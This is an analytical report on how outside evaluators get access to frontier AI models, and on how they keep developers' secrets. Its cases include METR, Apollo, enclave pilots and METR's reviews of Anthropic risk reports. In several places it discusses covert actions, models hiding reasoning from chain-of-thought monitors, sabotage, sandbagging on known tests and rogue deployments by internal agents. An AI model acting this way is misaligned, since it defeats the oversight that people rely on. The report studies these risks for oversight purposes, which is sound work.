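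Evaluators report their first findings to the developer, whose staff may reproduce them, dispute them or fix the problem. The two sides then agree on what to publish. OpenAI has the final say over the system card, but it first lets the evaluator check its summary for factual errors. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship as lopsided, since there are no uniform rules on what companies must allow.

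Evaluators need OpenAI's approval to publish their own reports on unreleased models. One contract excerpt makes all outputs of "Non-Public Models" confidential, including outputs of versions and snapshots that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date. OpenAI never releases most early checkpoints or helpful-only versions, so results from them stay confidential after the model launches. These results are often the most direct evidence of what the model could do without its safeguards. Another excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

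An evaluator can avoid the approval process by independently rerunning its tests on the released model. This works well for findings about ordinary use but doesn't help with those that depended on the raw chain of thought or on switching off the filters.

### METR's two evaluations of 2026

In June, METR (2026) tested the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a version it calls "railfree", which apparently lacked the usual safeguards. It could also read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up its Codex coding software, answers to a METR questionnaire about risk, some of its own test scores and information about internal incidents. METR does not state how long it had for the evaluation.

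In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks through an API (a connection for programs) over 10 business days, half the 20 days in the EU Code.

METR wrote its own post about GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it, a condition METR had also accepted for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The two sides informally agreed that OpenAI would look only for confidential information and intellectual property. METR reports that it changed no conclusions because of the review and that it may freely publish anything based only on information that is now public. OpenAI could still legally block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

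For Opus 5.5, METR drafted a summary for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. Anthropic therefore could not attribute statements to METR without its approval, but this is a weaker right for METR than being free to publish a different text. The system card's executive summary says that external testing was consistent with Anthropic's own conclusion about how far the model speeds up AI research. METR had assessed that question, but the executive summary leaves out its caveat that it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

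I trust METR's statement that OpenAI did not interfere with METR's conclusions, but it covers only one occasion. The contract would have allowed OpenAI to interfere if the conclusions had been worse.

### The British and American institutes

Government bodies also test unreleased models by voluntary agreement. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Department of Commerce, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. The British position was less clear at first. Politico and the UK government had reported that companies had promised UK AISI early access, but AI Lab Watch suspected that these reports stemmed from a summit session where nobody had made a specific commitment.

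CAISI tested GPT-5's cyber, biological and chemical capabilities and the safeguards around them. UK AISI covered the same fields and tried to break through the safeguards. It also examines what models do without being told to. For example, it tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for behaviours including self-preservation, and for signs that the model recognised when it was being tested.

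Neither institute seems to have had special publication rights in these cases. Anthropic's evaluators may publish after the company has reviewed and possibly redacted their work, and the Future of Life Institute records no exception for UK AISI. For GPT-5, it describes one set of rules for all evaluators and does not suggest that the institutes had more access to the model than the non-profits.

A government body's main advantage is that it can receive classified information from other parts of the state. The Frontier Model Forum thinks outside assessment is particularly helpful in classified fields, where developers may lack the data or expertise. A government scientist with clearance can check a model's answer about a weapon against classified information, while a non-profit without clearance may be unable to tell whether a plausible answer is dangerous or wrong. A government can also act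 on a finding it is not allowed to publish, for instance by warning the agency responsible, whereas an evaluator under a strict NDA may be able to tell only the developer.

### Apollo's case for looking deeper and earlier

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. If a model behaves better in tests for that reason, an evaluator who sees only its outputs will underestimate the danger.

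Apollo's best evidence that models behave better when they suspect a test comes from an experiment with OpenAI on o3. When the researchers removed passages from the model's reasoning in which it speculated that it was in a test, the rate of covert actions (secretly acting against its instructions) rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a correlation between suspicion and good behaviour. The edits may have affected the model in other ways, though, since it was continuing from reasoning it had not written. The ordinary test still caught many covert actions, but at a little over half the rate found with the passages removed.

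Reading a model's chain of thought can show that it suspects a test only if the model writes that suspicion down. Anthropic's researchers found that its model Mythos Preview explicitly expressed awareness of testing 0.8% of the time, but they found signs of awareness in its activations 6.5% of the time. A newer technique found signs of unstated awareness 16% of the time. These figures depend on how well the tools interpret the activations, which is hard to check independently.

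Apollo asks for access to activations and raw chain of thought, the ability to fine-tune models, and versions with fewer safeguards. It also wants "steerable endpoints", which would let an evaluator dampen the model's internal signal that it is being tested. Developers would not have to hand over the weights. Apollo wants outsiders to get the same kinds of access as the company's own testers, unless the company can show that they don't need it. I find this rule persuasive where the tools already exist, but a company that never examines its models' internals would not have to let outsiders do so.

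Apollo would gain work from deeper access, so it matters that others have reached similar views. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* also recommends standard access for third parties. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation cannot establish whether a model has merely learned to evade monitoring, because doing so requires deep access to internal systems.

Apollo Research also argues that evaluators who see only the final checkpoint miss risks that arise earlier. Training may teach a model to hide a bad tendency without removing it, so the finished model may look safe even though an earlier checkpoint would have shown the problem. By then, the developer's staff may also have been using the model for months. Apollo Research proposes that outsiders review training runs and report only their conclusion, so that the developer's secrets stay private. It concedes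 that developers know far more about their own training than an outsider could learn, but argues that spotting a scheming model, one that covertly pursues its own aims, takes separate expertise, which an evaluator can build up across several companies if such reviews become normal.

The concern about timing predates 2026. METR published a post in January 2025 on why pre-deployment testing is not enough, and UK AISI recommends testing at intervals over a model's life, including when a model in training overtakes the previous best. The early checkpoints OpenAI supplied for GPT-5 only partly address this concern, because evaluators had them for at most three weeks and could not follow the training itself. One remedy is to embed evaluators inside the company. thezvi reports that OpenAI's later agreement with Apollo also covers records of how staff intervened in training.

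### What developers reply

The Frontier Model Forum wants outsiders to receive "only the minimum information necessary", with training data and weights protected as intellectual property. It thinks a representative version of the model and existing documents may be enough for evaluators who use their own methods. It also prefers tests on models that are released or close to release, so that the findings describe real capabilities and not "development artifacts". This is a good reason to test the launch candidate, because an early checkpoint may fail in ways that the product does not. It is a weaker reason to skip earlier versions, because a company's own staff may already be using one before outsiders have finished testing, as happened with GPT-5.

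"Minimum necessary" is also difficult to apply when nobody yet knows what is wrong. An evaluator looking for a hidden tendency often cannot name the document or activation that would reveal it. The developer could do so more easily but has less reason to look for an embarrassing result.

On security, developers can point to incidents in 2026 at two of OpenAI's outside testing partners. OpenAI reports that at one of them, the cybersecurity tester Irregular, a misconfigured environment gave models access to the public internet. This supports strict rules on where tests run, but is less relevant to whether evaluators should read activations. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) discuss technical safeguards for deeper remote evaluation, and Apollo suggests isolated environments for sensitive work. But Apollo leaves the details to the research community, so a company worried about theft can fairly ask to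 see a working design first.

The resources needed to support outside testing are harder to judge from outside. The Forum writes that fully replicating a developer's tests takes substantial time and computing power, and that few people combine skill in testing models with expertise in fields such as biology. Anthropic once reported that working with METR required significant scientific and engineering support. AI Lab Watch could not see why plain API access, including to a version without filters or safety training, should be difficult to provide. OpenAI has since provided roughly that to several organisations for one model, which suggests that a large developer can manage it. Access to activations and training records would take more resources, and no company has published a figure.

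## How evaluators keep developers' secrets

An evaluator that wants deeper access has to persuade developers that it can keep what it learns confidential. METR has published an outline of how it tries to protect this information. Its rules mainly guard against leaks in conversation and through its computer systems. They also limit the harm a dishonest employee could do, because each person knows only part of what METR knows.

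### One unreleased model inside METR

METR assigns information to six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed". The four in between aren't named in its outline of the policy. METR's methods, tasks and infrastructure presumably belong there, since they are open to more staff than siloed information is and METR eventually publishes much of this work. The policy also covers METR's relationships with developers, its policy work and its funding. METR prefixes Slack channels and documents with their level.

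When a developer gives METR access to an unreleased model, the model gets an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when both people in a conversation know which model it is, and they call its developer the "playful-panda lab". Only the researchers directly involved may know who the developer is, when the evaluation takes place and what the model can do.

METR's agents, the programs that let a model use tools and work through a task, are public, and core staff can read the software that analyses the results. Changes made to this code for a new model could reveal the model's name or features, so for each evaluation METR creates a secret copy that only the project group can open.

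Only the project group can send prompts to the model or read its outputs. A researcher logs in with a phishing-resistant method and connects to METR's private network, where an intermediary server checks each request before passing it to the model. The evaluation platform also checks that a researcher has permission for a model before showing any of that model's transcripts.

Software can't stop people from talking, so new METR staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR warns them about calendar entries that appear on meeting-room screens, thin walls, and bets on public prediction markets about subjects they may have inside knowledge of. It also warns them not to confirm that METR lacks access to something. Suppose a journalist asks whether METR has access to five companies' unreleased models. If staff answer "no" for four of them and "no comment" for the fifth, the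 journalist can infer that METR has access to the fifth. A "no" in March followed by "no comment" in April also suggests when access began, and perhaps that a release is coming. "No comment" therefore protects a secret only if staff also say it when there is no secret. As a result, they can't freely tell the public which companies have not given METR access.

When METR's staff comment publicly on developers, they may use only public information. They may say that METR found one company's model better than another's at autonomous tasks. Outside official statements, they should not say that no company has a model close to doing some task, because listeners could take this as a hint about unreleased models. The developer also reviews METR's formal reports on unreleased models.

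### The security incidents of 2026

In December 2025, an outside auditor, Insight Assurance, judged that METR's security controls were suitably designed as of 1 August 2025. The opinion, in METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025), does not cover how well the controls worked over time. It applies to METR's main evaluation platform but not to the separate areas where programmers try things out.

The first of two incidents that METR (2026) disclosed began outside that platform. In March, a researcher with no access to sensitive models was running AI agents on a personal rented server, behind a Google login. The researcher had built the app with AI help, and a flaw in it silently turned off the login and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked an agent for its API key, the code that lets a program use a developer's models, and over three weeks used about $600,000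 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free.

METR was slow to notice because its own tests use models heavily and often produce strange errors. It wasn't paying for the credits, so no bill alerted it, and it couldn't set a spending limit on that kind of key. Limiting each person's access still contained the damage, because the key worked only for models that anyone could buy. The researcher had none of the keys to unreleased models, hidden chains of thought or models without safeguards, which METR controls more tightly.

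The May incident came closer to exposing developers' secrets. METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to access frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to search for weaknesses and tried to phish staff. At about the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query a database through its public transcript viewer. The database should have held only results from non-sensitive models, but it also contained some sensitive outputs.

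An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. The hackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw or reached unpublished data. METR had taken the entry point offline after the tip-off, then restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw.

So developers are right that every outside evaluator is another place from which information can leak. The barriers between METR's projects did not protect sensitive outputs once they were in the wrong database. But neither incident involved model weights, and the known loss was computing credit. Developers' other partners can also be a risk. In April, *Unauthorized Users Accessed Claude Mythos, New Reports Suggest* (Alger, 2026) relayed reports that an unauthorised group may have accessed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had offered only to selected partners.

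METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal systems and made its credentials expire sooner. It showed its account of the incidents to several AI companies before publishing it and made minor wording changes they suggested.

### RUSI's ranking of the risks

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has tried to work out which kinds of access create which risks. Its paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), draws on the views of 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, government and cybersecurity, gathered mainly through three online workshops in late 2025. Google supported the project. The paper covers only access to closed models by independent evaluators and researchers, not by regulators or police.

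The authors rate how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. A high rating means that the access is a main route to the harm, which says little about how likely the harm is. These are some of their ratings:

| Access to | Model theft | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts its purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Medium | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
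| Model internals, read only | High | Medium | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Model internals, with power to change them | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Training data | Not rated | Low | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Evaluation data and results | Not rated | Medium | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that being able to change a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access overall, and that access to prompts, outputs and evaluation results is the least risky. Even so, they rate the risk of accidental exposure as high for evaluation results, and such an exposure happened at METR in May. The ratings are expert judgements that they call indicative, and most of their examples do not involve third-party evaluation. The closest example is LLaMA, which Meta sent to approved researchers in 2023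 and which soon appeared in full on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Meta had given out the weights themselves, which is much riskier than giving access through the kind of interfaces METR uses.

The paper recommends that developers, evaluators and governments agree on shared access tiers. It offers the AL1 to AL3 scale of Charnock and colleagues as a candidate, though it changes that scale by moving raw chain of thought from AL1 to AL2 and some activations from AL3 to AL2.

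The paper also recommends least privilege, meaning that evaluators request only the access a test needs and developers build interfaces that make it hard to extract more. It recommends time limits too, with credentials that expire automatically, contracts with end dates and checks for dormant accounts. A key that expired after a week would have cut short the three weeks of misuse at METR.

The paper assigns all the technical safeguards to developers, and most of the procedural and contractual ones to developers and evaluators jointly. METR's experience suggests that evaluators need technical duties too, since both faults were in systems that METR or its staff had set up.

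### How a secure enclave hides both the model and the test

METR's system depends on people following rules and on engineers setting up computers correctly. A secure enclave could reduce that dependence, because the evaluator would never hold the weights. The enclave could also hide the test questions from the developer, which an ordinary interface can't do. A developer who knew the questions could do more than inflate scores. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that the developer could also train a model to underperform on them, or to behave safely only on them.

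An enclave relies on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into a chip. The chip derives a private key from them and uses it to sign messages, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. While the enclave runs, the chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key so that the server's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a hash (a short fingerprint) of the software it is running, which produces a signed statement called an attestation.

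Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how two parties can use such a chip:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs them, and the evaluator prepares the questions and the scoring code. Each can give the other a mock version to write code against.
2. One party rents and starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
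3. Each party requests an attestation and includes a fresh number in the request, so that nobody can pass off an old one. It compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. Most of the software is open source and builds identically every time, so either party can work out the expected fingerprint for itself.
4. Both upload their code and private material through encrypted connections.
5. Each reviews the other's code, and nothing runs until both approve.
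6. The enclave runs the test, sends the agreed results to the evaluator and shuts down, destroying the temporary key.

The review in step 5 is difficult because the code may be secret too. A developer that could submit hidden code might use it to copy the questions out. Trask and colleagues let each party black out parts of its code, as long as those parts use only functions from an approved list. A function that adds two arrays of numbers, for example, can't send anything over a network. The evaluator then doesn't know exactly what the hidden code computes but can be fairly sure that it doesn't leak the questions. The results also need limits, because although a single score reveals almost nothing about the weights, scoring code that could output files of any length might leak the weights piece by piece.

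Both parties still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, whose lowest-level software is closed-source, and assume it won't collude with the company running the server. Researchers have also broken earlier enclaves, for instance by measuring how long a computation takes and its other side effects.

### From stand-ins to a commercial model

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran a first pilot in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the pilot used stand-ins for the secrets: GPT-2, an open model from 2019, and five rows of a biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Moving the material into the enclave, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and the participants spent the rest writing the test and agreeing to it. The outside researcher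 could see the model's full architecture, which a developer would want to hide in a real test.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot double-blind evaluation of a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, using real unpublished questions. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested the model with safety prompts from MLCommons, a benchmarking consortium. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the responses.

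The pilot ran only on NVIDIA H100 chips in Google's own cloud. Because Google both developed the model and ran the server, the evaluators had to trust the chip manufacturers more than usual not to help Google. Using another company's cloud would separate these roles, but Google would have to send its weights there. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, citing work published in 2023. Half of the paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation.

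Google presents the enclave as an improvement on arrangements that already worked. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write that contracts and promises not to log prompts had "long kept" outside tests confidential. The enclave lets an evaluator check more of that confidentiality for itself. But the pilot used Flash Lite, a small model already on sale, so it does not show how well the method would work for a large model a week before launch.

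Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has tested a much larger model in an enclave, with deeper access. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the think tank ran GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, on eight NVIDIA chips and read its activations with a tool from UK AISI. McCann-Sayles and Verma write for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave platform. Because GLM-5.1 is an open-weight model, no developer had to trust the enclave with a secret.

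The enclave's encryption slowed these tests by 33% to 38%, compared with 5% to 7% for ordinary use. The inspection tool makes the processor send the chips many small instructions where it would normally replay a recorded sequence, and the enclave has to encrypt all this traffic. McCann-Sayles and Verma give times for only one set-up, in which a run took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with inspection and 2.168 seconds with inspection inside the enclave. Most of the delay came from the inspection tool, and they think a better design could remove some of it.

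A frontier model may need a cluster of chips. In the 2024 pilot, Trask and colleagues warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal something about the model, and listed this as a problem for further research.

### What each party can still see

The evaluator can work on the developer's premises, use a remote interface or run its test in an enclave.

| | Evaluator can see | Developer can see | Evaluator must trust | Developer must trust |
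|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the premises | Whatever the developer opens, including code, documents and staff | Potentially all the work done on its machines | That the developer shows what matters and doesn't exploit the test | The visitors' discretion about what they remember |
| Remote interface | Outputs and any internals the interface provides | Prompts and outputs, unless it really keeps no logs | The developer's promises about logs and about which model is answering | The evaluator's staff, passwords and storage |
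| Enclave | Agreed results and the visible parts of the developer's code | The visible parts of the evaluator's code, but not the questions | The chip manufacturer, the cloud company and the reviewed software | The same, plus the limits on what results can leave |

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, called on-site work the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". METR and Redwood have since done it at OpenAI. On-site work suits questions about how a company supervises its models, because the answers come partly from documents and staff. An enclave suits evaluations that run a fixed set of secret questions and return a short result. Evaluators who need to read long transcripts would have to negotiate for more output, and the developer would then have more reason to worry about what that output reveals.

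An enclave's attestation can establish which file ran in the test, but the auditor needs separate evidence that the company's product runs on the same file. McCann-Sayles and Verma's claim that auditors know they are testing the correct weights depends on that evidence. An evaluator testing an unreleased model in an enclave would still need something like METR's codenames, because its staff would know that the model exists.

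## METR's reviews of evidence that companies do not publish

Developers can show trusted outsiders confidential documents as well as models. Anthropic began doing this with METR in August 2025, when it shared a draft risk report, a document in which a developer argues, with evidence, how dangerous its models are. METR received both the full text and the version Anthropic meant to publish. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise as practice for duties that Anthropic might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing dangerous models.

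METR had published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports by November 2026. In each, METR judges whether Anthropic's conclusion is right and, separately, whether its report gives good enough reasons for that conclusion.

| Review | Anthropic's conclusion | What METR had beyond the public text | Is the conclusion right? | Does the report support it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Full report, internal review, test data, written answers, interviews | Yes | Yes, with three significant issues |
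| March 2026 | Very low risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Full report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Yes | Partly, as several supporting claims are weak |
| May 2026 | Very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research | Additional non-public materials | Yes, on later evidence | No |
| October 2026 | Low risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Internal version of the report only | Apparently yes | METR questioned the methodology |
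| November 2026 | Low risk from automated research | Private report and extensive internal data | Yes | METR thinks the models may already have crossed an early-warning threshold |

### What Anthropic showed METR in 2025

Anthropic used "sabotage" to mean harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might hide a flaw in code for a future model to exploit. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long tasks, could not hide its reasoning on complex ones and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

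According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the full report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, raw samples from earlier alignment tests and the evidence behind an internal ruling that Opus 4 was below a threshold for autonomy. Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early version of the model.

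METR then sent an "assurance checklist" of assumptions on which its judgement would depend, for example that Anthropic knew of no tool or technique that would make the model more capable than METR had seen. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, since they might notice a false one. It also got permission to interview employees who had not read the answers, which is a good check because they can't simply repeat them. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but it had managed only one interview by the time it published, which is weak support.

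Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the company's redactions, which covered details of how it filters training data, trains its models and conducts internal research, and how its models differ across generations. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were true, whether it had weighed them fairly against the public interest, and whether any cut mattered to METR's disagreements. METR found the cuts small, justified and correctly marked in the public text, all of which readers usually have to take on the company's word.

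METR pressed for a summary of how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in capability between models. Anthropic added that it had given METR an estimate of the growth in effective compute, which measures how much computation a fixed set of algorithms would need to reach the same performance. Anthropic kept the estimate secret, and METR accepted this. METR could not directly verify the figure, so it was relying on Anthropic on this point, and the public was relying on METR.

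### A claim that public readers could not have checked

Anthropic's case depended partly on people and software reading Opus 4's chain of thought. If a model writes out a harmful plan, a monitor can catch it. This protection weakens if training has penalised the model for writing suspicious things, because the model may learn to act the same way without writing them. In its checklist, METR therefore asked Anthropic to confirm that it had not directly trained the chain of thought to win human approval, or penalised the model for reasoning about deception and similar behaviour.

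Anthropic first replied that such training pressure had been negligible. METR asked for details. When Anthropic investigated further, it found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible and revised sections of its report.

A reader of the public report could hardly have discovered this. A chain of thought that shows no suspicious reasoning looks the same whether the model had none or had learned not to write it down. The evidence is in Anthropic's records of the model's training, which the public doesn't have. If METR had not asked, Anthropic might well have published a report that relied on the mistaken answer.

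The correction also affected METR's verdict. METR objected that Opus 4 could have learned not to put misaligned reasoning into words, and so might show very little sign of bad motives. It rated this a significant issue and said it only "mostly" agreed that the model could not hide its reasoning. It also had less faith in Anthropic's alignment tests, since Opus 4 might have recognised them as tests without saying so. METR still thought the risk was low, largely because Opus 4's capabilities were limited.

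Anthropic's staff found the training pressure after METR asked a good question. METR depended on them to search properly and report an awkward answer, which they did. Anthropic later published information about such pressure in the system card for another model, Haiku 4.5.

METR's comments changed the report in other places too. An earlier version of its review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new. Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication under a non-disclosure agreement, but made no changes to it.

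### Opus 4.6: a right conclusion with weak support

In February 2026 Anthropic gave METR a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the public version had five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property and the fifth as protecting public safety, though one of the four was only commercially sensitive. METR thought Anthropic could have published part of one redacted passage with little downside, but it had no serious objection to the redactions.

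METR learned more from its private correspondence with Anthropic. When an answer satisfied METR, it downgraded its objection or marked the issue as resolved. For example, METR wanted to know why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. Anthropic explained privately and METR dropped the point, but readers don't know what the explanation was. In another answer, Anthropic disclosed that one set of experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably less capable at the task than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that capability but slightly more worried about undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

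METR did not assess whether each of these private facts belonged in the public report. Its verdict on the redactions therefore covers only passages that Anthropic wrote and then removed, but a company can also withhold information by leaving it out from the start.

Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but did not. METR rephrased one minor point to reveal less about how training had changed between Opus 4.5 and 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident in this because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

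Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's draft, and METR then dropped two significant and six minor issues. METR published its reviews of both versions, and its summary (METR, 2026) recommends the review of the first version. That seems right, because a revised report shows how well a company responds to criticism but reveals less about how well it assesses risk without help.

In May METR reviewed a different argument, a section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on whether Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noted that its own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to similar surveys. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as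 a negative one.

The March review had already discussed a survey of this kind, in which none of 16 staff believed that Opus 4.6 could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had originally answered that this was likely or already possible, and all five changed their answers after a follow-up, which METR feared might have put pressure on them. But suppose the final answers were sincere and the 16 were a random sample. If 17% of all staff believed the opposite, the chance of drawing 16 who did not would still be

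$$(1-0.17)^{16} \approx 0.05$$

so at the usual 95% level the survey can't exclude a dissenting group of that size. With 15 answers the limit rises only to 18%. In a survey that small, one miscounted answer is a sign of carelessness but barely changes the evidence, which was weak to begin with.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports of the model automating any key field. If it had relied only on Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed.

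In all three reviews so far, METR agreed that the risk is very low, but it judged Anthropic's reasoning differently each time. In October 2025 it found the evidence for the main parts of the argument rigorous enough in total. In March its confidence came partly from the model's record after release, and in May it needed later evidence to agree at all. A company doesn't have that later evidence when it decides whether to release a model. The failure of Anthropic's argument in May therefore matters more than its correct conclusion for judging whether the company's own process can catch a dangerous model in time.

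METR also reviewed the changes Anthropic was expected to make. Its updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) repeats that the report does not adequately support its conclusion.

### Two levels of access to the August 2026 report

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), with very different access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had engaged them before it announced broader access for independent evaluators. Anthropic could again veto or redact the review, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi says METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that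 the risk is low.

The lack of redactions is not strong evidence of openness here, because reviewers who had seen only the report had little other confidential information to reveal. For the review of the section on automated research, by contrast, METR had the private report and extensive internal data, and in exchange Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material.

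In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thinks those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, was more definite. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes her as saying that, from her reading, it looks as if Anthropic's models have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

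METR published the review together with its own study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work lasted from 12 August to 29 October, and Anthropic provided data on training and computing power, benchmark scores of unreleased models, forecasts and staff interviews. According to thezvi, METR estimated that capabilities had been improving roughly twice as fast as before since October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. The unreleased models were important to this result because, thezvi writes, with only the public ones someone could still argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace.

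METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the outset that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. thezvi reports that Anthropic also cut the analysis of various bottlenecks. Readers need that analysis to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

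ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a response from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and give others "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is serious, because faster progress elsewhere would increase the danger METR was studying. But outsiders again cannot tell which reason lay behind a given cut. The redactions did not hide the main finding, which was worrying.

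Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR acknowledged that the public must rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, on uncutnews.ch, reproduces the passage in German. Anthropic had cut only small amounts in October 2025, when METR saw much less. If the most useful evidence is also the most valuable to competitors, deeper access informs the evaluator more than it informs the public.

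### Reviewing an argument and building an assessment

In its reviews of sabotage risk, METR started from Anthropic's claims. It graded the main ones on how adequate the information was and how rigorous the analysis was, said how far it agreed, and sorted its objections by severity. This method finds weak reasoning efficiently and leaves a public record of what the company claimed, but the company chooses which dangers to discuss and which evidence to present.

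A reviewer can point out a gap in a company's argument but may lack the data to fill it. In May, METR complained that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research well before automating it completely. METR would have needed internal data to measure this effect, and it designed its autumn study to do so.

In an independent assessment, the evaluator chooses the question, decides what evidence would answer it, and draws its own conclusion. This takes longer and needs more cooperation than reviewing a company's argument, since the company still supplies most of the data. The result is also harder for others to check. Readers can compare METR's review of Anthropic's argument with Anthropic's own account, but they may have only METR's account if it builds an argument from secret data.

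METR used to be cautious about how people described its work. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says that nobody should consider METR to have "audited" GPT-4 and Claude in its early tests of them. It calls the tests informal pilots or research collaborations and gives the non-disclosure agreements as one reason they were not meaningful oversight.

### The pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI

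METR had already tried building its own assessment on a larger scale earlier in 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. The pilot worked as follows:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. It also answered questions about what the models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was.
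2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote a public report on all four companies. It sent them a draft one week before the planned publication date, as a notice and not a request for approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

METR also drew on its own tests of public models, published research and a separate project in which one of its researchers worked inside Anthropic. It concluded that internal agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust.

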